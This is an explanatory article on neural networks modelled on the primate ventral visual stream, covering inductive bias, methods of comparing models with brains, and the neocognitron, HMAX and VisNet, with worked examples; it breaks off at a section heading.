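# Neural networks modelled on the ventral visual stream and what they show about inductive bias

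## The ventral stream, inductive bias and how models are compared with brains

The ventral visual stream is a chain of areas in the primate brain that supports object recognition. It begins at the back of the head, where signals from the eyes reach the cortex, and runs forward into the temporal lobe. For more than forty years, researchers have built artificial neural networks that copy parts of this chain. These networks are programs made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes a response to the next layer. Training gradually changes the weights until the network performs a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph.

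Between 2012 and 2014 several groups found that networks trained in this way respond to images much as neurons in the ventral stream do, and match those neurons more closely than any earlier model did. The reason is less clear, because the networks had wiring loosely modelled on the brain's but had also learned from very large collections of labelled photographs, and either could explain the resemblance.

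### The areas of the stream

Signals from the retina pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, to the primary visual cortex (V1). From there they travel to V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Most of what is known about single neurons in these areas comes from macaque monkeys, which recognise objects about as well as people do and make similar mistakes.

A neuron's receptive field is the region of the image that can change its response. Neurons further along the stream have larger receptive fields and respond later. *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* (Kar and DiCarlo, 2024) gives the following approximate values for the central ten degrees of vision (a thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees).

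| Area | Receptive field | Delay after the image appears | What drives many of its neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1° | 50 ms | Edges and bars at one orientation |
| V2 | 2° | 60 ms | Textures |
| V4 | 4° | 70 ms | Curved contours |
| IT | 10° | 90 ms | Faces, bodies and other complex forms |

The last column simplifies the biology. Most of those preferences come from experiments with small sets of hand-made images, and experiments with large sets of natural images show that IT neurons are far more varied. A typical IT neuron responds to many different objects, so an object's identity is encoded in the pattern of activity across a population of neurons and seldom in a single cell.

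Damage to the rear of the stream causes blindness in part of the visual field. Damage to IT can leave an animal able to see but poor at telling complex objects apart, although the deficit is not always severe and some studies found none. Connections also run from later areas back to earlier ones, but most of the models pass signals forward only. The justification is that IT carries reliable information about objects some 100 milliseconds after an image appears, which leaves little time for signals to go back and forth between areas.

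### Simple and complex cells

The idea that such a chain could build up recognition in stages goes back to recordings from V1 in anaesthetised cats. In *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) shone spots, slits and edges of light on a screen and recorded from 303 cells, classifying 233 as simple and 70 as complex.

A simple cell has separate, adjacent zones in which light either raises or lowers its firing. It responds most strongly to a slit of light that just fills an excitatory zone. Turning the slit by more than five or ten degrees, or moving it into a neighbouring zone, usually weakens the response greatly. A complex cell also has a preferred orientation, but its response depends much less on the slit's position. One complex cell in the study responded to a narrow horizontal slit more or less anywhere in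 a field three degrees across.

Hubel and Wiesel proposed wiring that would produce both simple and complex cells. A simple cell could take its input from a row of geniculate cells, whose small round receptive fields together make up a bar. A complex cell could take its input from several simple cells that share an orientation and differ slightly in position, so that an edge anywhere in the area excites at least one of them. They also imagined repeating this step, so that a cell fed by complex cells might respond to a whole form in many positions. The brain would then not need thousands of detectors for each form. They called this scheme tentative and warned against taking it literally.

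*How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) describes the simple cell's operation as AND-like, because several inputs have to be active together, and the complex cell's as OR-like, because any one active input is enough. AND-like steps make a unit more selective, and OR-like steps make it more tolerant. HMAX, a hand-built model from 1999, consists largely of alternating AND-like and OR-like steps.

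### Core object recognition

DiCarlo and colleagues narrowed object recognition to "core object recognition", which means identifying an object in a glance of less than 200 milliseconds, with no advance hint of what or where it will be, despite changes in position, size, pose and background. Kar and DiCarlo add that the image should lie within the central ten degrees of vision. The definition excludes objects that are half hidden or tightly crowded. According to *Beyond core object recognition*, recognising these probably takes more than one forward sweep through the ventral stream.

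The hard part of object recognition is invariance, which means recognising an object even though nearly every encounter with it produces a new pattern on the retina. DiCarlo and colleagues imagine a world in which each object always produces exactly the same pattern. A recognition system there could store patterns and look them up, and it would scale to almost any number of objects. In the real world, the same car produces very different patterns when it moves, turns or drives into shade, while two different cars seen from the same angle may produce similar ones. A recognition system therefore has to ignore large differences between images and respond to small ones, depending on what caused them.

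The responses of a population of neurons to one image define a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The points for all views of one object form a curved surface, which DiCarlo and colleagues call an object manifold. In the retina, the surfaces for different objects are tangled like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, and no flat boundary can separate them. In IT they are flatter and further apart, so a weighted sum of the responses of a few hundred neurons, with a threshold, is enough to identify objects across moderate changes of position and size. The stream puts information already present in the retina into a form that a simple readout can use, without adding any information about the object.

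### Inductive bias

A network that learns to do the same also has the problem that its training images never determine what it should do with new ones. Suppose every cat in the training set is on the left of the picture. A rule that finds cats anywhere and a rule that finds them only on the left fit those images equally well. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Without any such preference, a learner could not generalise at all.

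Inductive bias has several sources. One is the network's architecture, since its wiring and operations make some functions easy to compute and others impossible. The bias they fix before any training is the architectural prior. Another source is the objective, the quantity that training improves. A network trained to name objects can discard information about lighting, whereas a network trained to fill in missing pixels has to keep it. The learning rule, the procedure that changes the weights, also matters. Most networks use some form of gradient descent, which takes small steps in whatever direction reduces the error and so reaches some solutions more readily than others. Initialisation, the choice of starting weights, determines where that descent begins.

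Training data fit the definition of inductive bias less well, because the definition concerns what happens when the data are the same. But the images a network was trained on, its visual diet, shape its responses to new images just as its wiring does, so they also affect how it compares with a brain. In practice, data and design can be hard to separate. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained their networks on randomly cropped and mirror-flipped copies of photographs, a standard method. The flipped copies train a network to treat left and right as rarely relevant to naming an object, which a designer could also have built into the wiring.

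### What convolution assumes: a worked example

Counting weights is the easiest way to see how much an architecture can rule out. Suppose a layer turns a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels into a map of 28 by 28 responses, 28 being the number of positions that a window of 5 by 5 pixels can take along each side of the image. The count here excludes biases, the constants that networks usually add to each sum.

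If every unit in the map receives every pixel, the layer has 1,024 × 784 = 802,816 weights. This fully connected layer has no built-in assumptions about how the pixels are arranged, so it can learn equally well if the pixels of every image are shuffled in the same way.

If each unit receives input only from its own 5 by 5 window, the number of weights falls to 784 × 25 = 19,600. This restriction assumes that the useful patterns at this stage are local. Neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same edge or surface, and later layers, whose units cover more of the image, can capture relations between distant parts. Receptive fields in the ventral stream grow in a similar way from earlier to later areas.

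The last step is to make all 784 units use the same 25 weights, which is called weight sharing. Combined with local connections, it gives a convolution, in which one small filter slides over the whole image. This builds in the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. The assumption is reasonable for photographs of objects that can appear anywhere, but less so for passport photographs, where the eyes are always near the same spot.

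A fully connected layer could compute the same convolution if 783,216 of its weights were zero and the rest repeated the same 25 values. But training would have to find that arrangement among all the others, whereas the convolutional layer starts with it.

When an object moves, the responses of a convolution move across the map with it, so convolution alone does not make a network invariant to position. Many networks therefore add pooling, which combines the responses of nearby units, for example by taking the largest, so that small shifts matter less. Pooling resembles what complex cells do. Weight sharing has only an approximate counterpart in the brain, because neurons that look at different places have separate synapses. Kar and DiCarlo describe this counterpart in V1, V2 and V4, where neurons with similar preferences are repeated across the visual field.

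### Linear predictivity

Researchers test whether a network resembles the ventral stream by showing both the same images and comparing their responses. No one knows in advance which unit corresponds to which neuron, and they may not correspond one to one. Linear predictivity avoids the need to pair them by predicting each neuron's response from a weighted sum of many units' responses.

*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) uses typical data. Two macaques looked at 2,560 images of objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds while electrodes recorded from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. Each image appeared about fifty times, for a tenth of a second each time, and each site's response was its average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

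Write *y* for one site's responses to a set of images and *X* for the responses of all the units in one layer of the network. The task is to find weights *w* such that *Xw* comes close to *y*. A layer can easily have more units than there are images, in which case many different weightings fit perfectly and most of them are useless on anything new. Ridge regression deals with this by choosing the *w* that minimises

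‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + λ‖*w*‖².

The first term is the error, and the second is a penalty on large weights. The researcher chooses the penalty's strength, λ, by trying several values on images set aside for this purpose. The penalty gives the comparison method an inductive bias of its own. Ridge regression is the default in *BBScore* (Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari, 2026), a toolkit for such comparisons. Schrimpf and colleagues used a related method, partial least squares, which first compresses the units' responses into 25 components.

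The score is based only on images left out of the fitting. Gokce and Schrimpf, for instance, fit on 90 per cent of the images, predict responses to the remaining 10 per cent, correlate the predictions with the recordings, and repeat this ten times. Schrimpf and colleagues take the median over the sites in an area, then average over the splits.

Even a perfect model would fall short of a correlation of 1, because a neuron responds somewhat differently each time it sees the same image. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach despite this noise. Researchers estimate it by splitting the repeated presentations into two halves and correlating the average responses in one half with those in the other. If the halves correlate at 0.68, the Spearman-Brown formula, which corrects for each half containing only half the data, gives the full average a reliability of 2 × 0.68 / (1 + 0.68),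 or about 0.81. The highest correlation to expect from a noiseless model is the square root of that, about 0.9. A network that correlates at 0.63 has therefore reached 0.7 of the ceiling. Some researchers report this ratio and others report its square, the share of explainable variance (here 49 per cent), so the same result can look different from one paper to the next. According to Kar and DiCarlo, the best models explain 50 to 60 per cent of the explainable variance in V4 and IT.

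### Representational similarity analysis

The other common method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), involves no fitting. As Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) explain in *Representational geometry*, it compares which pairs of images produce similar responses in each of two systems. For each system, the researcher measures the distance between the response patterns to every pair of images and collects the distances in a table. The researcher then compares the tables, so it doesn't matter that one system has 168 recording sites and the other 50,000 units.

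Three images are enough to show the steps of the comparison: a cat on grass, a dog on a carpet and a car on grass. A hypothetical brain area has two neurons, which fire at rates of (8, 2) for the cat, (7, 3) for the dog and (1, 9) for the car. The straight-line distance between cat and dog is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4. Model A has three units, whose responses in the same order are (0, 5, 1), (1, 5, 2) and (4, 1, 1). Model B also has three units, but they respond mainly to the background, with values of (6, 1, 0), (1, 6, 0) and (5, 1, 1).

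| Pair | Brain area | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1.4 | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| Dog and car | 8.5 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Cat and car | 9.9 | 5.7 | 1.4 |

Model A ranks the three pairs in the same order as the brain area, so the rank correlation between their columns is 1. Model B reverses the order, so its correlation is −1. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend comparing ranks because researchers seldom have reason to expect distances in a model to be proportional to those in a brain recording. Real studies use many more images, and 92 images give 4,186 pairs.

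RSA has its own noise ceiling, usually given as a range. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes how to find it from several subjects' recordings. The upper bound is the score of the table of distances that best fits all the subjects, since no model could score higher. To find the lower bound, the researcher computes the best table from all the subjects but one and tests it on the one left out.

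Regression and RSA can give different results for the same network. Regression can ignore most of a layer and rely on the few units that help, so a network can score well even if much of what it computes has no counterpart in the brain. RSA in its basic form uses the whole layer without reweighting its units. The meaning of a claim that a model is "brain-like" therefore depends on which measure was used. There are also doubts about whether either measure can tell one mechanism from another.

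### Brain-Score, and the question of wiring or training

Brain-Score is a public collection of such tests, with a website that ranks the models people submit. In the 2018 version, the overall score was the unweighted average of linear predictivity for V4, linear predictivity for IT, and a measure of whether the same individual images are hard for a model and for human observers. Tests for V1 and V2 followed. The platform now covers dozens of datasets, according to MIT's *Brain-Score* project page, and has expanded to models of language. Its creators reasoned that almost any model can do well on one laboratory's favourite experiment, and that a model of the whole stream should be tested on many experiments at once.

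A score of this kind reflects a finished network's architecture, objective, learning rule, starting weights and visual training data together, so ranking finished networks does not separate their effects. Biology does not suggest an obvious answer either. DiCarlo and colleagues proposed in 2012 that each patch of cortex might have built-in operations that help to untangle objects even with random connections, and that it also learns to respond alike to images that follow one another closely in time, since these usually show the same object. Eye movements alone supply around 100 million examples a year of objects shifting across the retina, and experiments that altered this experience changed how tolerant IT neurons were to differences in position and size.

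When a network predicts IT well, the fit could come mostly from its wiring or mostly from its training. If it is mostly the wiring, an untrained network should already show much of the resemblance, and networks with different wiring should differ even after training on the same images. If it is mostly the training, quite different architectures should score similarly once they have seen enough of the right images. The answer could also differ between V1 and IT, or depend on how much data a network gets. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) gives one reason to expect a complicated answer. Among markedly different trained networks, scores for V2, V4 and IT barely varied, but in V1 the networks with a front end built to match known properties of V1 neurons scored clearly higher.

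## How the neocognitron and HMAX compute

The models that preceded today's trained networks are easier to analyse because their designers wrote most of the computation by hand, took some values from recordings of neurons and left a small part to learning. The two most influential are the neocognitron (1980) and HMAX (1999). Both implement Hubel and Wiesel's proposal about simple and complex cells and apply it several times in sequence.

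### The neocognitron

In 1975, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that learned to recognise patterns, but it treated the same pattern in two places as two different patterns. Fukushima (1980) addressed this in *Neocognitron* by alternating two kinds of layer. Cells in an S-layer detect a feature at one place, as simple cells do. Cells in a C-layer respond to that feature anywhere in a small neighbourhood, as complex cells do.

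The neocognitron's input is a 16 by 16 grid of light-sensitive cells, followed by three pairs of S- and C-layers. Each layer contains 24 cell-planes. A cell-plane is a grid of cells that all respond to the same feature, each at its own place in the image. The cells in a plane have identical input weights, so the neocognitron already had weight sharing, and each S-layer performs a kind of convolution. The planes shrink from 16 by 16 cells in the first S-layer to one cell each in the last C-layer, where each cell's receptive field covers the whole input.

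Write *x*ⱼ for the signals that reach an S-cell from its window, which covers 5 by 5 cells in every plane of the layer before. The cell's response is

*u* = *r* · φ[ (1 + Σ *a*ⱼ*x*ⱼ) / (1 + (2*r* / (1 + *r*)) · *b* · *v*) − 1 ], with *v* = √(Σ *c*ⱼ*x*ⱼ²).

The *a*ⱼ are excitatory weights, which learning can increase. The quantity *v* is the output of an inhibitory cell that measures the overall strength of the input in the window, and *b* is the weight of that cell's connection, which learning can also increase. The *c*ⱼ are fixed and get smaller towards the edge of the window. The function φ leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The constant *r* sets the strength of the inhibition.

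When a cell learns, its weights grow by

Δ*a*ⱼ = *q* · *c*ⱼ · *x*ⱼ and Δ*b* = *q* · *v* / 2,

where *q* is the speed of learning. Connections from active inputs get stronger, and so does the inhibition. Together these rules turn the S-cell into a template matcher. Suppose a cell has learned from a single pattern *p* and its starting weights were too small to matter. Putting the learned weights into the formula shows that the cell responds to a new input *x* only if

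*s* = Σ *c*ⱼ*p*ⱼ*x*ⱼ / (*v*ₚ*v*ₓ) > *r* / (*r* + 1),

where *v*ₚ and *v*ₓ are the values of *v* for the two patterns. The match *s* is 1 when the new input is the old pattern at any brightness, and 0 when the two have no active inputs in common. Fukushima set *r* to 4 in the first S-layer and to 1.5 in the other two, which puts the thresholds at 0.8 and 0.6. A larger *r* helps the network to tell similar patterns apart but makes it less tolerant of distortion, so the value has to be a compromise.

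A C-cell receives signals from a small patch of one S-plane, 5 by 5 cells in the first two C-layers. It adds up its inputs using fixed weights, corrects the sum for the average activity of all the S-planes at that place, and passes the result *z* through the function *z* / (0.5 + *z*), which levels off as *z* grows. When *z* is 2 the response is 0.8, and doubling *z* raises it only to 0.89. One strongly active S-cell is therefore enough to make the C-cell respond strongly. If the pattern moves slightly, another S-cell in the patch becomes active instead, and the C-cell's response barely changes.

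### Learning without labels

The neocognitron learns without labels. Each time an image appears, the program compares S-cells from different planes whose receptive fields lie at nearly the same place, and picks the most active one as a candidate. If a plane has several candidates, only the strongest remains. The program updates that cell's weights by the rule above and makes the same change to every other cell in its plane. Planes without a candidate stay unchanged. Because planes compete at each place, they come to specialise in different features.

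Fukushima uses the letter A as an example. One plane in the first S-layer might respond to the peak at the top of the letter, and others to the places where the crossbar meets each side. A cell in the second S-layer responds when all three parts appear in roughly the right arrangement. The C-cells in between let each part shift a little, so the letter can be somewhat distorted and still match. Small parts recur in many letters, so the number of planes does not have to grow in proportion to the number of patterns.

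In the main simulation, Fukushima showed the network each digit from 0 to 4 twenty times, in random positions. By the end, each digit activated one cell in the last layer, and that cell responded to no other digit. It kept responding when he moved the digit, changed its size or shape slightly, or added some noise. The network could also learn all ten digits, but only with carefully chosen settings and order of presentation. He suspected that 24 planes per layer were too few, but his computer lacked the memory for more.

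Fukushima acknowledged that copying weights across a plane was an assumption. He did not know whether real synapses change together in this way, or what mechanism could make them do so.

### HMAX: edge filters and the first maximum

Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio at MIT kept the alternating S and C layers but made the C-step a plain maximum. *What you need to know about the state-of-the-art computational models of object-vision* (2014) traces the name HMAX, short for "Hierarchical Model and X", to the psychologist Mike Tarr, who used it in a commentary on Riesenhuber and Poggio's paper.

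In the 1999 version, people set everything below the top layer by hand. According to Serre and Riesenhuber (2004), the tuning and pooling of its early and intermediate units were only qualitative. In *Object Recognition with Features Inspired by Visual Cortex*, Serre, Wolf and Poggio matched the early layers to recordings more closely and had the model extract its intermediate features from photographs. Their version has four layers, S1, C1, S2 and C2, followed by a classifier.

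**S1.** The first layer applies Gabor filters to a grey image. A Gabor filter is a patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edges, and it responds strongly to an edge or bar that lines up with the stripes. Its weight at the point (*x*, *y*), measured from the filter's centre, is

*G*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*X*² + γ²*Y*²) / 2σ²) · cos(2π*X* / λ),

Here *X* and *Y* are the coordinates of the same point after a rotation by θ: *X* = *x* cos θ + *y* sin θ and *Y* = *y* cos θ − *x* sin θ.

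The angle θ is the filter's orientation, so *X* is the distance across the stripes and *Y* is the distance along them. The wavelength λ is the spacing of the stripes, σ is the width of the patch, and γ sets how elongated the patch is. An S1 response is the sum of the pixels under the filter, each multiplied by the filter's weight at that point.

Serre and colleagues chose the filter settings by generating many filters and testing them with the gratings, bars and edges that physiologists use on V1. They threw out every filter whose responses did not fit those of real simple cells. This left filters of 16 sizes, from 7 by 7 to 37 by 37 pixels, at four orientations each, so the S1 layer turns one image into 64 maps.

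**C1.** The second layer groups the 16 sizes into eight bands of two neighbouring sizes and divides each map into square grid cells. For each orientation θ, each band and each grid cell, the C1 response is

*C*1 = max *S*1(*position*, *size*, θ),

taken over every position in the grid cell and both sizes in the band. In the finest band a grid cell is 8 by 8 pixels, so one C1 value replaces 128 S1 values. In the coarsest it is 22 by 22, and one value replaces 968. Different orientations stay separate, because a unit that took the maximum over them could no longer distinguish a vertical edge from a horizontal one.

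### A bar moves by two pixels

A row of eight pixels can show the effect of taking the maximum. The S1 filter is three pixels wide, with weights −1, 2 and −1, and each S1 response is the absolute value of the filter's output. A bar is one pixel with a value of 1 on a background of zeros. One C1 unit takes the largest S1 response across all eight positions. The last column of the table gives the sum of the S1 responses for comparison.

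| Image | S1 responses at pixels 1 to 8 | C1 (maximum) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bar at pixel 3 | 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 |
| The same bar at pixel 5 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Two bars, at pixels 2 and 6 | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Two bars half as bright, at pixels 2 and 6 | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 4 |

When the bar moves from pixel 3 to pixel 5, the S1 responses move with it and C1 stays at 2. The sum also stays the same, so tolerance to shifts is no reason to prefer the maximum. The other two rows show why the maximum is preferable. Two faint bars add up to the same total as one bright bar, so a unit that sums responds equally to one good match and two poor ones. The maximum depends only on the best match in the grid cell. This helps when an object appears against clutter, and it keeps a unit's response from growing just because a larger object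 excites more of its inputs.

The maximum also loses information. C1 has the same value for one bar as for two, so it doesn't encode how many bars there are or how far apart they are. If a bright bar and a faint one fall in the same grid cell, the faint one doesn't affect C1's value.

The tolerance ends at the grid cell's border. If the bar moves from pixel 7 to pixel 9, this C1 unit drops from 2 to 1 and the unit for pixels 9 to 16 rises from 0 to 2. HMAX relies on later layers to tolerate such changes.

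### Templates, the global maximum and the classifier

**S2.** The third layer compares small regions of the C1 maps with stored templates. Before the model can recognise anything, it cuts square patches out of the C1 maps of training images at random positions. A patch is 4, 8, 12 or 16 C1 units wide and includes all four orientations, so it consists of between 64 and 1,024 numbers. Each patch *P*ᵢ becomes the template of one kind of S2 unit, whose response to a region *X* of a new image is

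*S*2ᵢ = exp(−β‖*X* − *P*ᵢ‖²).

Here ‖*X* − *P*ᵢ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. The response is 1 when the lists are identical, and β sets how quickly it falls as the distance grows.

The smallest possible template covers a single C1 position. In this example, its value is 2 for vertical and 0 for the three other orientations, and β is 0.5. The bar in the example above gives a response of exp(0) = 1 whether it is at pixel 3 or pixel 5, because C1 is the same in both cases. A bar half as bright has a squared distance of 1 and gives exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. A horizontal bar of full brightness has a squared distance of 2² + 2² = 8 and gives exp(−4), or about 0.02.

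Like the S-step in the neocognitron, the S2 step in HMAX measures how well the input matches a stored pattern. The neocognitron divides by the strength of the input, so a faint copy of a pattern still matches it fully, but the Gaussian formula in S2 by itself gives a faint copy a lower score.

**C2.** The program compares every template with every position in all eight bands. The fourth layer keeps only the best result for each:

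*C*2ᵢ = max *S*2ᵢ(*position*, *band*).

*K* templates reduce an image of any size to *K* numbers. Each number measures how well one template matched the image at its best position and size, but that position and size are discarded. Two pictures that contain the same patches in different arrangements therefore get the same description. In practice, large templates limit this loss. Serre and colleagues shrank their photographs to a height of 140 pixels, and in the finest band a template 16 units wide covers 128 pixels, so the largest templates cover most of the picture and preserve its layout.

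Invariance to position is still only approximate. If an object moves by exactly one grid cell, the C1 pattern moves by one unit and the best match at C2 stays the same. If it moves by half a grid cell, only some of its edges cross a cell border, which changes the C1 pattern and usually weakens the match.

The last step is a classifier trained by ordinary supervised learning. In one version, a linear support vector machine applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the C2 values. It uses labelled examples to set the weights that leave the widest possible gap between categories. With 4,075 templates and 30 training images per category, Serre and colleagues classified 42 per cent of test images correctly among 102 categories, where guessing would get less than 1 per cent right.

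### What people chose and what the images supplied

The table sorts the parts of this version of HMAX by where they came from.

| Stage | Chosen by hand | Taken from physiology | Learned from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Gabor formula, four orientations | Sizes, widths and wavelengths, matched to V1 simple cells | Nothing |
| C1 | The maximum, separate orientations | Pooling ranges, matched to V1 complex cells | Nothing |
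| S2 | Number and sizes of templates | Bell-shaped tuning, as in IT neurons | The templates, copied from training images |
| C2 | Maximum over the whole image | No specific measurement | Nothing |
| Classifier | Type of classifier | Nothing | Weights, from labelled images |

Some entries could go in more than one column. Riesenhuber and Poggio chose the maximum mainly because of what it could compute, and recordings that supported it came later. The templates also depend partly on the labels. The procedure that copies them uses no labels, but Serre and colleagues took each category's patches from pictures of that category. They also discussed taking patches from random natural images.

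In the 1999 version of HMAX, even the S2 features were not learned. The simplest form of S2 combined pairs of orientations at the same place, and a larger form used every arrangement of four orientations in a 2 by 2 square of C1 units, which makes 4⁴ = 256 features. Learning took place only at the top, where each "view-tuned" unit stored the C2 responses to one view of one object.

Later versions of HMAX extended learning to higher layers. *What you need to know about the state-of-the-art computational models of object-vision* describes one that alternates S and C layers up to S4. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) describes another that replaces the Gabor filters with derivatives of a Gaussian and takes its S2 and S3 filters from training data. The proposed match between layers and brain areas also changed. Serre and colleagues suggested that C2 units could correspond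 to neurons in IT, but a later version placed them in V4, as Robinson and Rolls (2015) point out in *Invariant visual object recognition*. Physiological data closely constrained the early layers, but matching the later layers to brain areas involved more guesswork.

### VisNet: invariance from successive views

The wiring of HMAX and the neocognitron makes them tolerant to shifts. Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist who had recorded from IT neurons, proposed in 1992 that the brain could instead learn this tolerance from the successive images an object produces as it moves or turns. Peter Földiák had used a similar idea to learn tolerance to position in a one-layer network. Rolls extended it to size, viewing angle and other changes, and his group built it into a four-layer network called VisNet.

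VisNet also begins with Gabor filters. Its layers represent V2, V4 and the posterior and anterior parts of IT. Each neuron has its own random set of connections from one region of the previous layer, and neurons do not share weights. The neurons in a layer compete, so that typically only about 1 per cent fire in response to an image.

The weights change by the trace rule. Rolls (2021), in *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain*, gives it as

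δ*w*ⱼ = α · *ȳ*(*t*) · *x*ⱼ, with *ȳ*(*t*) = (1 − η) · *y*(*t*) + η · *ȳ*(*t* − 1).

The weight *w*ⱼ connects input *j* to the neuron, *x*ⱼ is that input's activity, *y*(*t*) is the neuron's response at time step *t*, and α is the learning rate. The trace *ȳ* is a fading average of the neuron's recent responses, and η, typically 0.8, sets how slowly it fades. When η is zero, the rule becomes plain Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the cells at both ends are active together.

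Suppose a neuron responds with *y* = 1 to a cup seen from the front and not at all to the cup seen from the side. After the front view, its trace is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. When the cup turns, the neuron stops firing, but its trace only drops to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The weight of each fully active input from the side view therefore increases by 0.16α. Under plain Hebbian learning it would not change, because the neuron is silent. After enough repetitions, the neuron responds to both views. A variant that works better uses the trace from the previous time step, so the weight change does not depend on the neuron's response to the current view, about which it may have learned little.

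VisNet's first layer learns without the trace rule, so that the network learns combinations of lines before it learns tolerance. A vertical and a horizontal line can form a T, an L or a plus sign, and a network that became tolerant to the position of each line separately would confuse these shapes. HMAX makes each orientation tolerant to small shifts in C1 before S2 combines them, but the arrangement stays roughly intact because the grid cells are small.

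The trace rule also has an inductive bias, the assumption that successive images usually show the same object. It can cover more kinds of change than pooling over position can. A shift affects every object in the same way, so a designer can wire in the right connections. But the effect of turning an object depends on its three-dimensional shape, and a new view may show parts that were hidden before. HMAX handles rotation only by storing several views. The trace rule needs suitable training sequences, so VisNet receives all the views of one object before the next object appears. Robinson and Rolls note that standard photograph collections, where a picture of one hat follows a picture of a different hat, do not provide such sequences.

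VisNet has stayed small by the standards of current networks. Zhang, Rolls and Feng (2026), in *Invariant visual object and face learning in the ventral cortical visual pathway*, changed the learning rule to

δ*w*ⱼ = α · *ȳ* · (*x*ⱼ − *w*ⱼ),

which weakens a strong connection when the neuron is active and that input is not. Earlier versions rescaled all of a neuron's weights after each step, which is hard to justify biologically. The authors scored the network by how similar its responses were across views of one object and how different between objects, with 1 as a perfect score. On nine objects with nine views each, the new form of rule averaged 0.92 and the old method 0.44. A version with 65,536 neurons per layer scored 0.85 on 100 objects and 0.50 on 800. These tests used the same views as the training, so they show how many objects the network can store and say little about views it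 has never met.

### From hand-built models to convolutional networks

The neocognitron is an ancestor of both HMAX and modern convolutional networks. Convolutional networks differ from it most in how they learn. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network with local, shared weights to read handwritten digits. They used backpropagation, which adjusts the weights in every layer to reduce the error at the output.

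Backpropagation begins by running an image through the network and comparing the output with the correct label. The difference gives an error *L*. The chain rule of calculus then yields the effect of each weight on *L*, working backwards from the last layer to the first, and gradient descent changes every weight by

Δ*w* = −ε · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where ε is a small step size. At a pooling unit that takes a maximum, the signal goes back only to the input that won, because a slight change in any other input would not have affected the result.

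HMAX cuts its templates at random from training images. If a template doesn't help distinguish cups from hats, the classifier can give it a low weight but cannot improve it. With backpropagation, misclassifying a cup can change even the filters in the first layer. Backpropagation also updates shared weights by adding up the changes computed at every position, whereas the neocognitron picks one cell in a plane and copies its change to the others.

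Convolutional networks kept the local connections, weight sharing and growing receptive fields, and many also kept pooling. A cell-plane is now called a channel or feature map. Fukushima's function φ, which sets negative values to zero, is the rectified linear unit that became standard decades later. Most convolutional networks dropped HMAX's fixed Gabor filters and replaced its Gaussian template match with a weighted sum followed by φ or a similar function. They also usually lack HMAX's explicit maximum over filter sizes, so they must learn much of their tolerance to changes of size from the training images.

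Rolls and his colleagues object to both weight sharing and backpropagation as accounts of the brain. They argue that a synapse has access to the activity of the two cells it connects, but not to the weights of distant neurons or to an error computed at the far end of the network. Zhang and colleagues add that networks this powerful could come to resemble neurons in IT without using the brain's algorithm. The argument about synapses is strongest against backpropagation as a theory of how the ventral stream learns. It is weaker against the claim that a trained network describes what the adult ventral stream computes, since different learning processes can arrive at similar weights.

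## What the hand-built models explained and where they failed

The designers of HMAX matched its early layers to recordings from V1, so tests against V4, IT and human behaviour are more informative than tests against V1. HMAX passed several of these tests when the images were simple, but did badly when objects varied widely in position, size and pose.

### Single neurons in IT and V4

HMAX's first success involved bent-wire objects that look like paperclips. In 1995, Nikos Logothetis, Jon Pauls and Tomaso Poggio trained monkeys to recognise them and then recorded from IT. Some neurons responded strongly to one view of one paperclip and more weakly as it rotated away. They kept responding when the paperclip moved or changed size, although the monkeys had learned it at only one size and in one place. Practice with that paperclip could not explain this tolerance, so it must have come from something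 the visual system already had, whether inborn or learned from other objects.

Riesenhuber and Poggio's 1999 model reproduced this pattern with units that each stored a single view. Pooling kept each unit's response fairly stable when the paperclip moved or grew, but the response fell as the paperclip turned in depth. The simulation showed that fixed pooling is enough to produce such responses, but not that the brain's tolerance has to be built in, since VisNet can learn a similar tolerance from successive views.

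Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor recorded how 109 V4 neurons responded to 366 simple shapes. Many of the neurons preferred a certain curve at a certain place on the outline, such as a sharp point at the top right. In 2007, Charles Cadieu and his co-workers modelled each neuron as an HMAX unit that combines C1 outputs from several places and orientations, choosing the combination that best fitted that neuron's responses. The fitted units also predicted responses to shapes left out of the fitting. HMAX's operations can therefore reproduce V4 tuning, but because each neuron was fitted separately, the study doesn't show whether the model would develop such tuning without being fitted to neurons.

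There is some evidence that some HMAX units respond like neurons in the ventral stream. Serre, Oliva and Poggio (2007), in *A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization*, used a later version of HMAX that took its templates from natural images. They report that some of its C2 units preferred outline shapes consistent with V4 recordings, and that its S2 units agreed with data on how V4 neurons respond to pairs of bars. They also point to a subclass of V1 and V4 cells whose response to two stimuli together is close to the larger of the two separate responses, as expected if those cells compute a maximum.

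### Recognising animals at a glance

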